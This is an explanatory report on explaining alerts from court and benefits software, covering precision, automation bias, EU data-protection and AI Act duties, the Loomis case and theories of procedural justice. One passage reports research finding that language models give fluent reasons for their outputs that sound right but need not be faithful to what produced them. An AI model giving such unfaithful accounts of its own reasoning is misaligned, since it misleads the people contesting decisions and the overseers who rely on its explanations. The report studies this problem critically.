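# Explaining automated alerts in court and benefits software: what users need and whether explanations help

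## What the software flags and what an explanation can contain

Courts and benefits agencies use software that examines case files and warns staff when something may need attention. These warnings, called alerts or flags, may concern a missed deadline, an unsigned form, a gap in a draft decision, a defendant's chance of skipping court, or a benefit claim that resembles past fraud. In most of these systems, the judge, clerk or caseworker who receives the alert (the decision-maker) still decides what happens next. The affected person is the litigant, defendant or claimant whose case the alert concerns.

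An alert is weaker than a recommendation, which proposes a decision such as release, refusal or a sentencing range. But a clerk who reads "appeal filed late" may act as if the alert settled the matter, and it then matters whether the clerk or the person who filed the appeal can find out where the warning came from. A general explanation describes how a system works overall, including its inputs, rules, testing and error rates, while a specific explanation gives the reason the system produced a particular output in a particular case.

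### Kinds of alert and who sees them

The simplest alerts come from checks on deadlines and completeness. In automated validation, software can test an electronically filed document against set conditions, then pass it, attach a warning or reject it. Texas courts use such software to verify that filings meet minimum standards because clerks could not keep up with the volume, according to *Improving document processing with automation*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). The vendor File & ServeXpress describes a product with two phases. At first, it flags possible problems only to the clerk. Later, it accepts or rejects filings on criteria the court has set, though the vendor still lists a final decision by court staff.

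Other software checks draft decisions. Insight, a tool of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), alerts the officials who write disability decisions to possible quality problems before a decision reaches the claimant. Some Chinese courts have software that compares a draft judgment with past judgments in similar cases and warns the judge when the outcome is unusual.

Judges see risk scores in reports that other people prepare. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US tool for the period between arrest and trial, produces such scores and is openly published. According to Advancing Pretrial's *Pretrial Readiness*, staff in most places look up nine facts about the defendant, and software then computes two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It also produces a flag for an elevated likelihood of a new violent arrest. In *Hardwiring Justice*, MacKenzie (2026),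 a retired US judge, warns that such a number can anchor a judge's view of the defendant, and advises judges to ask which tool produced it and whether the defendant has had a chance to challenge it.

Benefits agencies also flag claims for fraud and error, and these flags usually go to caseworkers. A January 2024 copy of SSA's list of its AI uses includes a model that estimates the probability that someone who manages another person's benefits is misusing the money, and one that picks out high-risk online claims for further review. A flag can also favour the claimant, as when another SSA model finds cases likely to succeed at a hearing and sends them to judges for priority. In either case, the claimant may notice only the review or the faster decision and never learn that software had a part in it.

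### What anyone can know about why an alert fired

When software uses fixed rules, an explanation can in principle give the complete reason for an alert, because a programmer wrote down the conditions that the case met. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a rule-based system that returns the relevant statutes with each suggested decision. When a case produces a contradiction, the system records the conflict so that an expert can resolve it and correct the rules.

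A rule that anyone can read may still give wrong results. Washington State's courts have software that suggests a filing date for electronic traffic tickets: the same day if the ticket arrives during office hours, otherwise the next court day. In July 2014, a change made the software treat calendar entries marked only as warnings as court closures. Washington Courts' *How is the filing date calculated in ETP when processing eTickets?* describes a court that was open all week but held no hearings on Mondays and Tuesdays. The software gave its tickets Wednesday's date, and staff had to correct each one by hand. The fix was to leave a two-minute gap in the calendar warning. A major advantage of a fixed rule is that the cause of an error like this is easy to state exactly once somebody looks for it.

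Statistical models take their weights from past cases, and some are simple enough to work out by hand. In the points table in Advancing Pretrial's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a 21-year-old defendant with a pending charge and one missed court date in the past two years gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points for the risk of a new arrest, which converts to a score of 4 out of 6. Without the pending charge, the defendant would get 3 points and a score of 3. A defence lawyer can redo this sum, and Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Requirements* (2022) tells courts to show all nine facts used in the assessment in every report. The sum doesn't show why youth should count for two points. That weight reflects how strongly youth was associated with new arrests in past data, and a lawyer would have to examine those data to dispute it.

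Even this is not possible with larger models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that a model's internal state can run to millions of interconnected variables. A printout of them would mean nothing to a layperson, so developers use approximations. One common method is to fit a simple model to the large model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained, and report the simple model's weights.

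Large language models, which generate text, will give a fluent reason for an answer when asked. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that a model generates this reason by the same process as the answer, without access to any record of how it reached the answer. The reason can therefore be plausible, meaning that it sounds right, without being faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output. The same input can also produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the result.

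A language model's stated reasons can still help predict its behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation of one answer helped an observer predict its answer to a slightly different case. They studied 18 models on cases about health, business and ethics, using language models as the observers. Reading the explanations cut the observers' errors by 11% to 37%, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. A stated reason therefore gives a caseworker a clue to the model's behaviour, but is not a record of how the model reached its answer.

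Real systems often mix these techniques. If a language model reads the date of service from a scanned letter and a fixed rule then counts thirty days, users can inspect how the rule counted the days but not how the model arrived at the date.

### One late appeal, six explanations

An invented case shows the differences. A court serves its judgment on Tuesday 5 May 2026. An appeal must reach the court within 30 days of service, and if the thirtieth day falls on a weekend or holiday, the deadline moves to the next day the court is open. A litigant without a lawyer submits her notice of appeal through the court's website on the afternoon of Thursday 4 June, the last day allowed. A clerk accepts it on Monday 8 June, and the software then displays the alert "Appeal filed late." The alert is wrong because this court goes by the date of receipt.

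| Kind of explanation | What the screen might show |
|---|---|
| Rule applied | A notice of appeal is due within 30 days of service of the judgment. |
| Data and their source | Service: 5 May, from the court's service log. Filing: 8 June, from the "date accepted" field. |
| Calculation | 5 May + 30 days = Thursday 4 June, a court day. 8 June is 4 days later. |
| Counterfactual | With a filing date of 4 June or earlier, there would have been no alert. |
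| Feature attribution | Lateness score 0.91, against an average of 0.10: filing date +0.48, no lawyer +0.21, type of case +0.12. |
| Past error rate | Of the last 200 late-appeal alerts in this court, clerks found 150 correct. |

Only the line about data shows the mistake directly. A clerk who sees "date accepted" can look up the date of receipt, and the litigant can produce the website's confirmation. The same question decided a real California appeal, *Gharraee v. Trader Joe's Co.* (2026), described on the legal site Law.co. The company's lawyers submitted a notice of appeal at 5:29 p.m. on the last day, 20 January 2026. Two days later they received a rejection with the reason "APPEAL DOCUMENTS CANNOT BE E-FILED", and the court did not file the notice until 17 February. The Court of Appeal held that the January date counted. The starting date can be just as contentious. *E-Service Gotchas*,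 by the law firm WSHB, describes a dispute over whether a clerk's email with a copy of an order started the 60-day period for an appeal.

When an alert names the rule it applied, both sides can check whether that rule was the right one. In *Gharraee*, the ordinary 60-day period would have ended on 8 December, by the plaintiff's own calculation. But after the company sought a new trial, she accepted a reduced award, which gave the parties until 20 January to appeal. Software that applied only the 60-day rule would have flagged a timely appeal as six weeks late. As far as the opinion shows, the rejection notice in that case gave the real reason, since the local court did exclude appeal documents from electronic filing. The Court of Appeal found that exclusion invalid because it conflicted with statewide rules. From the stated reason, the company's lawyers could tell which rule to challenge,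 which they could not have done from the word "rejected" alone.

Users can catch counting errors when the software shows how it calculated a deadline. In *Gharraee*, the thirtieth day was a Sunday and the following Monday was a public holiday, so the deadline fell on the Tuesday. A program without that holiday in its list would have given the wrong date, but anyone with a calendar could have caught the error if the program showed its calculation.

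A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have received it with £45,000. They want such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time, and stress that none of this requires disclosing the system's internal logic. For the late appeal, the counterfactual points the litigant to the filing date, where her receipt is useful. But it does not show which field the software took that date from, and it would look just as convincing if the 30-day rule were the wrong rule.

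There is also more than one true counterfactual. If the court had served the judgment on 7 May instead of 5 May, the thirtieth day would have been a Saturday, the deadline would have moved to Monday 8 June, and no alert would have appeared. A litigant who knows that the judgment reached her on 7 May needs this version. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen to suit the person's circumstances.

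Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. It makes little sense for a fixed rule, so the line in the table assumes that the court has instead trained a statistical model on past filings. The shares sum to 0.91 (0.10 + 0.48 + 0.21 + 0.12). A clerk can see from them that not having a lawyer raised the score, although it has no bearing on whether an appeal is late, and the litigant could immediately object to that. Neither of them can work out a deadline from these numbers. The objection also depends on whether the attribution accurately reflects how the model produced the score, which has to be tested separately.

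The past error rate is a general explanation and has no bearing on 4 June or 8 June. One alert in four has been wrong, which gives the clerk a good reason to open the file before rejecting anything. The litigant can use the rate to argue that an alert alone is weak evidence. She would still need the receipt for contestation, meaning a challenge to an output or decision with some chance of having it corrected.

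### How often the alerts are right

A system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. People tend to overestimate it because it depends on how common errors are as well as how good the check is. Suppose an office checks 1,000 draft decisions, of which 100 contain an error. The check catches 80 of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 170 alerts, or about 47%, are correct.

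| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft contains an error | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Draft is sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The check finds 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on only 10% of sound drafts. Yet of its 170 alerts just 80 are right, a precision of 47%. In general, if *b* is the share of drafts with an error, *s* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound drafts that it wrongly flags, then

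precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

In an office where only 20 drafts in 1,000 contain an error, the same check produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Its precision drops to 14%, although the software has not changed.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how reliable the alerts are. The check handles 890 of the 1,000 drafts correctly, or 89%, while a program that never raised an alert would score 90%. NCSC reports that the Texas filing software's accuracy rose from about 60% at the start to almost 95%. This is a real improvement, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of its flags were correct.

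Nobody can work out the 47% figure from the reason attached to a single alert, either. If each of the 170 alerts came with a sentence such as "The draft does not discuss the claimant's limited use of the left hand," the sentence would have the same form, and could be equally well written, in the 80 correct alerts and the 90 false ones. A judge who checked it against the file would learn whether that draft has a gap. The 47% describes the whole batch, including the hundreds of sound drafts that this judge never sees, and can be calculated only if somebody records how each alert turned out. The 20 faulty drafts without an alert have no reason attached.

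An alert system's precision can drift far from what its owners expect. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions justified the wide use of a housing benefit algorithm with a pilot in which two of every three "high risk" claims involved a wrong payment (Big Brother Watch, 2024, *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*). Over three years of live use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate (The Guardian, 2024, *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error*). Precision had fallen from about 67% to about 33%, and a caseworker who saw only the label "high risk" could not have noticed.

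### Overreliance and alert fatigue

Overreliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to follow a system's output even when it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A clerk who rejects the timely appeal because of the alert commits an error of commission, while a judge who signs one of the 20 faulty drafts because no alert appeared commits an error of omission. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* also distinguishes people who follow the system without checking readily available contrary evidence from people who follow it despite knowing of that evidence. An explanation that points to the filing receipt might help a clerk who never looked at it, but it is less clear what it would do for one who had already seen the receipt and trusted the software anyway.

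Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts because too many of them are wrong or irrelevant. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, one of whom called alerts "just part of the furniture". Some doctors no longer noticed alerts, while others dismissed them based only on the title or layout. Some found interpreting them exhausting, which suggests that a longer explanation on every alert could make matters worse. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common these reactions are, and clerks work in different conditions from ward doctors.

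Counting dismissed alerts is a poor substitute for asking users why they dismissed them. Doctors override some kinds of medication alert more than 90% of the time, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message. In the worked example above, a judge who made no mistakes would still dismiss 90 of the 170 alerts.

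### What it means for an explanation to help

Claims that explanations "help" can refer to at least five different results. One is understanding, which means the clerk can say why the alert fired or predict whether it would fire in a similar case. Another is better decisions, measured by how often the clerk reaches the right outcome overall. A third, narrower result is catching wrong alerts. If 150 of 200 alerts are correct, a clerk who follows all of them is right 75% of the time but catches none of the 50 mistakes. An explanation that persuades a hesitant clerk to follow alerts more often may therefore raise overall accuracy while the clerk still rejects timely appeals that were wrongly flagged.

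For the affected person, the most important result is a successful challenge, which depends as much on a receipt, a time limit and an official with power to correct the record as on the explanation. The fifth meaning is trust, and more trust is an improvement only where the alerts are trustworthy.

People often cite studies that measure one of these results as evidence for another. *Features of Explainability* (2022) notes that explanations change people's own ratings, such as how well they think they understand or how fair a decision seems, more readily than their measured performance. In its own experiment, however, people who received counterfactuals were more accurate than those who received no explanation. Romeo and Conti conclude from their review that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias.

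Whether an explanation appears to help also depends on what the comparison group sees. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment with loan requests, included a condition in which people saw the system's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on test cases, but no explanation. It is harder for an explanation to improve on this than on an alert alone, because a clerk who already knows that one late-appeal alert in four is wrong has a reason to look for the receipt before reading any explanation.

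## What the law requires and what explanations are for

If software wrongly flags a litigant's appeal as late, she can count on an explanation only if someone has a duty to give her one. In the European Union, that duty may come from data protection law, the AI Act or the right to a fair trial, but many alerts fall outside all three.

### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Where the organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if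 they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human review, give their own view and contest the result.

The word "solely" excludes most alerts in courts and benefits offices. If a clerk reads the alert, opens the file and then rejects the appeal, a human has taken part in the decision. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) concludes that the GDPR's right would apply only to "robot judges". The tools that courts use leave the judgment to a person. Germany's OLGA, for example, sorts cases and searches files.

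That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The German credit agency SCHUFA calculates credit scores but leaves lending decisions to banks. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes how a German court asked whether Article 22 applies when a bank relies heavily on the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it does. By analogy, a fraud flag that caseworkers almost always follow might count as an automated decision even though a person signs the letter. An agency would reply that its caseworkers check every flagged file, and the claimant would then need evidence of how often those caseworkers disagree with the software.

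Even without Article 22, the litigant with the late appeal can in principle use the ordinary right of access to learn the filing date the court has recorded, which is the fact she needs.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The leading ruling on "meaningful information" came from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. An Austrian court held that the agency had broken the GDPR because it had neither explained the logic of the assessment nor properly justified its failure to do so. The agency gave her no further information, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and the court that heard her complaint asked the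 Court of Justice what the agency had to do in practice.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The Court's press release added that she must be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used. One of the ruling's main conclusions, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, is that neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result.

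This last suggestion is a counterfactual explanation, which on its own may not reveal where the software found a wrong date. The duty to identify the data used covers this. Read literally, the words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible account of the model's behaviour that nobody has checked against what the model did. This matters because many explanation methods only approximate the model.

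Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access where trade secrets were at risk was therefore unlawful. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this process as a closed procedure. It has a weakness for alerts, because a judge who studies the secret weights in private does not know when the litigant pressed "submit", and the litigant, who could supply that fact, may not see the weights.

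### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers software that only assists a human decision. Its main duties concern the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts.

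Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain an output. Most of this is general explanation, and it goes to the court or agency, not to the litigant. The article requires the developer to report the system's level of accuracy but doesn't mention precision, so the developer of the hypothetical draft-checking software described earlier could truthfully report high accuracy without disclosing that most of its alerts were wrong.

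Article 14 requires the developer to make it possible for the people who supervise the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. If a clerk can dismiss an alert but cannot see which date it is based on, the clerk has no way of knowing when to dismiss it.

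Article 86 gives affected people their own right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

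This right is broader than the GDPR's because the decision need not be fully automated, but it may require a less detailed explanation. An agency could write, "Software selected your claim for review, and a caseworker then found undeclared income." That describes the software's role and the main element of the decision, but not why the software picked the claim. If the review finds nothing wrong and payments continue, there may be no adverse decision, and so no right to an explanation, even if the review took three months.

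### Alerts that the AI Act may leave out

Some alerts don't count as AI under the Act. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover a program that adds 30 days to a date of service and compares the result with the filing date. That may be reasonable for software that anyone can check by hand, but it means the Act doesn't require anyone to show the calculation.

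Article 6(3) also exempts systems that fall within a listed use but do not materially influence decisions. A system qualifies if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, contain examples similar to the alerts that courts and agencies use.

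| Alert | Probable treatment under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Court fee unpaid | Not a high-risk use: ancillary administration |
| Form incomplete, to go back to the applicant | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Contradiction in a finished decision | Exempt if correcting it does not change anyone's rights |
| Finished decision departs from past decisions | Exempt if a person properly reviews the difference |
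| Document scored as "less useful" to the assessment | Too evaluative for the procedural exemption |
| Claimant profiled as a fraud risk | No exemption, because the system profiles a person |

The late-appeal alert is harder to classify. The Commission treats software that assigns cases to judges as ancillary, but says this classification could change if the software also assessed a procedural condition, such as whether the court has jurisdiction. The appeal deadline is a similar condition, and a litigant who misses it loses the appeal without a hearing. If a language model reads the dates from scanned letters, there is a good argument that the system is high-risk.

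A check on a draft decision qualifies for this exemption as an improvement only if it refines finished work without altering the rights or economic position of the people affected. This condition is harder to meet when the check finds more serious errors. A program that corrects cross-references meets it easily. But if a program flags that a draft refusal of disability benefit ignores a medical report, the official may respond by granting the benefit, which changes the claimant's economic position.

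Under the draft guidelines, software that compares decisions with earlier ones must give some explanation to qualify for the exemption. The person who reviews the case must consider all the material behind the original assessment, and to make this possible the system "should not only flag, but also provide information on the discrepancies". Merely flagging a judgment as unusual would not meet that standard. The comparison is also allowed only after the human assessment is complete, so it is not entirely clear whether the exemption covers a warning on a draft that the judge can still rewrite.

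Developers cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer or by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts, since the European Commission would assess the parts together. But developers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must keep a record of that assessment, which national authorities can request, and enter the system in an EU database. Until 2026, the entry had to briefly explain why the system was not high-risk. Lawmakers have since deleted that requirement, so outsiders can find out which exemption a developer relies on but not the developer's reasons.

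### When the duties begin

The European Union made the deletion in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending law of 8 July 2026 also postponed the main high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14. For the court and benefits systems listed in Annex III, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

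Systems already in use before the new date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A court that installs alert software in 2026 and does not change its design may therefore have almost four years before these duties apply to it.

It is unclear whether Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, applies yet. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that obligations the amendments do not address keep their original dates. On that reading, people have had the right since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk was postponed. An agency could therefore argue that no system will legally count as high-risk before December 2027. A claimant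 could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay it. The text seems to support the claimant's reading better, but the special rule for systems already in use would still help the agency.

Lawmakers justified the delay mainly by the lack of technical standards explaining how developers can comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one relevant standard, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Raposo, who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

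### Fair trials, and a contrast from Wisconsin

The right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights already requires courts to give reasons for their judgments and let both sides see and comment on the material before the court. Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case law on how this applies when a judge uses AI, but older rulings give some indication. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction argued that his landlord had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court ruled against him without addressing the argument, and the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A court would risk a similar violation if it dismissed an appeal because of a "late" alert and ignored the litigant's receipt.

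However, this duty only requires a judge to address arguments that could decide the case, and the required detail varies with the circumstances. A litigant who never learns that an alert influenced the judge has no reason to raise an argument about it that the judge would have to answer.

American courts approach the question through the constitutional guarantee of due process. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin reviewed the sentence of Eric Loomis, whose pre-sentence report contained scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores indicated a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company kept secret how it weighted the factors.

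The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could check the inputs, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. For later cases, it ruled that a score may not determine the sentence and that the judge must explain which other factors independently support it. The report must also warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

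Loomis received the data but not the calculation. The data would be enough in the late-appeal example, where the error is in a date. But someone who wanted to object that the tool gave too much weight to youth would also need the calculation. A defence lawyer can make that objection to the Public Safety Assessment because its points table is published. Unlike the procedure in the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, the Wisconsin approach also allowed the calculation to be withheld from the court. One of the judges, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

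In March 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of the judiciary, adopted Resolution 615, a set of rules for AI in the courts. The resolution bars courts from basing judicial decisions on systems that assess people's personality or behaviour to predict reoffending, so a score like Loomis's could not support a sentence there. It sorts permitted systems into high and low risk, and it requires that people be able to question and review AI results. It defines explainability as a clear understanding, "whenever technically possible", of how the system reaches its results, and that qualification is a large one for language models.

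The Brazilian rules classify software that detects departures from usual decisions as low-risk if courts use it for internal control and consistency and it does not replace human assessment. The European exemption is similar. Both systems therefore impose lighter duties on software that warns a judge that a judgment is unusual than on software that drafts the judgment. However, a judge who expects the warning might change the result to avoid it.

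### Four views of why litigants should get an explanation

None of these laws settles what a good explanation must contain. Metikoš and van Domselaar identify three open questions: whether explanations should be general or specific, whether they must be faithful to what the system did or can be a plausible approximation, and whether courts should choose a system that people can understand even if it is less accurate. They argue that the answers depend on why litigants should be able to contest AI, and they look for possible reasons in theories of procedural justice.

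The utilitarian theory they discuss comes from the economic analysis of law. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, held that procedures should minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the procedure. Suppose a court spends €4,000 explaining 200 late-appeal alerts, at €20 each, and the explanations let litigants overturn 30 of the 50 wrong ones. If each wrongly rejected appeal costs society €500, the explanations prevent €15,000 of harm and the court should provide them. At €100 per appeal, they prevent only €3,000 of harm, which is less than the court spends on them, so it should not.

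Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, rejected that kind of calculation. He thought that people who have the law on their side have a right to win, and that those 30 litigants suffer a moral harm that savings elsewhere do not cancel. But he did not think they could demand the most accurate procedure imaginable, and he left it to each society to decide democratically how much to spend on preventing such harm.

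Dignitarian theories, which are also based on rights, start from the idea that a litigant should be reasoned with as a rational person rather than processed as an object. An explanation is then valuable because it lets her take part in the argument, even when it does not change the decision. Relational theories also treat procedures as important in themselves, but put more weight on how officials treat people. They draw on research in which people valued fair treatment whether or not they won, apparently because they took it as a sign of whether the authorities regarded them as full members of society.

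### How the theories answer the three questions

The utilitarian, Dworkinian and dignitarian approaches all support explanations specific to the case. The first two do so because such explanations are better for finding errors in the case, and the third because they are better for joining the debate about it. ADELE, a pilot system that predicts case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, offers only a general account of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, gives reasons for each classification. INACIA's method is preferable under all three approaches, provided that the reasons are true.

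Specific explanations are less obviously preferable for alerts, because only a general explanation includes the past error rate. Utilitarians have another reason to want general information, because an error in widely used software affects many litigants at once. They would also reserve expensive explanations for important cases, although thousands of small errors can add up.

The theories differ on whether explanations must be faithful. If the purpose of an explanation is to correct errors, an unfaithful one is useless or harmful, because it leads the litigant to contest a factor that hardly affected the output. A utilitarian might still accept an opaque system without faithful explanations if it saved enough money, but Dworkin's theory does not allow giving up faithful explanations for savings.

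The dignitarian case for plausible explanations relies on a comparison with human judges. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), whose argument Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, point out that nobody inspects a judge's brain. Litigants contest the reasons given in the judgment, even though upbringing or mood may really have moved the judge. Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding more of software would be a double standard.

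But a judge's stated reasons have a legal effect that an approximate explanation of software lacks. An appeal court can set the judgment aside if it finds those reasons bad, whatever the judge privately thought. If a litigant refutes a plausible but false account of why the software flagged her, the actual cause remains, and the software will flag the next person for the same reason. The comparison with judges works only when a person adopts the explanation as the official ground for the decision and the decision is set aside if that ground is refuted. Critics also worry that a reassuring but inaccurate explanation makes a biased system seem legitimate.

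For Dworkin, courts should not use an understandable model if it leads to more wrong judgments than an opaque one. But the comparison should count the errors that remain after people have had a chance to object. Suppose an opaque model errs in 80 of 1,000 cases and an understandable one errs in 100. If litigants correct 10 of the opaque model's errors and 40 of the understandable model's, 70 wrong decisions remain with the opaque model and 60 with the understandable one. If challenges were less effective, the order could reverse, so the choice depends on how well litigants can challenge errors as much as on how accurate the models are.

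There are reasons to doubt that. Most litigants and their lawyers cannot audit software, and some scholars call the belief that information alone enables people to protect themselves a "transparency fallacy". On the other hand, the trade-off may not arise. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that understandable models can predict reoffending as accurately as opaque ones, though they may cost more to develop. The trade-off is harder to avoid with language models, because a rule requiring interpretability might exclude them from courts entirely.

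Relational theory judges procedures by impartiality, trustworthiness, respect and the opportunity to be heard. An explanation must therefore be specific enough for the individual litigant to respond to, in language she can use. The general error rate also matters because it affects whether the court deserves her trust. A false explanation fails the standard of trustworthiness even if it gives her something to argue about. A small gain in accuracy would hardly justify a system that leaves poor or unrepresented people unable to reply. Metikoš and van Domselaar think this approach could protect contestation best because it takes into account whether people can actually use the right.

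Metikoš develops the practical side in a doctoral thesis on the right to an explanation of judicial AI, defended in June 2026. In an interview published by D-ITP, he calls explainability "a final check" and stresses that using it takes time, knowledge and money. Courts should therefore consider who will bear this burden before they introduce a system. He would rather see AI used in a case against a large company suspected of fraud than in a social welfare case. This preference sensibly takes into account who can defend themselves, but benefits agencies have an incentive to use AI in welfare cases because they process many small, similar ones.

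### The case for tolerating opaque systems

In *AI in Justice*, the Peruvian law professor Renzo Cavani (2026) defends some opaque systems. He argues that courts want AI for its efficiency, that efficiency depends on accurate predictions, and that the most accurate systems are too complex for people to understand, so a loss of explainability is inevitable. In his view, whether that loss is acceptable depends on what the system does, especially how far it interferes with the decision that the judge must justify.

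His own example of a demanding use is a system that advises judges on precedents. If such a system recommends deciding for the plaintiff and following precedent X, it must also show how far precedent X supports that result, as a human judge would have to. Other systems only give information to a person who then decides, and these may have no legal reasoning to set out. On this view, an opaque program that sorts incoming mail by type of case would be easy to defend, because a judge never has to justify the sorting in a judgment.

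If Rudin is right about reoffending, explainability does not always have to fall as accuracy rises. Cavani's test does not depend on that trade-off, because one could accept that opacity is sometimes avoidable and still think it harmless in a mail sorter.

Measuring interference is a more serious problem. The alert "Appeal filed late" is harmless in form because it only gives information, but if the clerk treats it as settling the matter, the case ends before a judge has written anything. The alert's influence can range from small to decisive depending on whether staff open every file, and the software is the same either way. Metikoš accepts that courts may use language models for low-impact tasks such as checking grammar, but admits in the D-ITP interview that it is "quite difficult to determine" when a task has significant impact. Cavani's test therefore needs evidence about how people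 respond to a system as well as a description of its function.

### Should judges disclose their use of AI in their reasons?

Some legal scholars would extend the judge's existing duty to give reasons. A judge would have to state whether, how and at what stage an AI system was used, how much of its output went into the judgment and what part it played in the result. A stricter version would also require an explanation of the system's internal logic. This approach is attractive because the explanation would appear in a document that the litigant already receives and an appeal court already reviews, and because the duty would not depend on whether a developer had classified the system as high-risk.

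The stricter version requires something judges often cannot provide. As Metikoš and van Domselaar observe, a judge who uses a system without faithful explanations has no better access to its workings than the litigant. A technical passage in the judgment would then probably come from the system's supplier, and the judge could not defend it if the litigant challenged it.

Simple disclosure is more realistic, but it has drawbacks too. It takes time, which reduces the savings that led the court to buy the software. It may give the losing side a new ground of appeal in cases where the software made no difference, and a judge who foresees this has a reason to say as little as possible. Readers can also learn to skip standard wording, as doctors learn to skip alerts. The warnings that Wisconsin requires, for example, are much the same from one report to the next.

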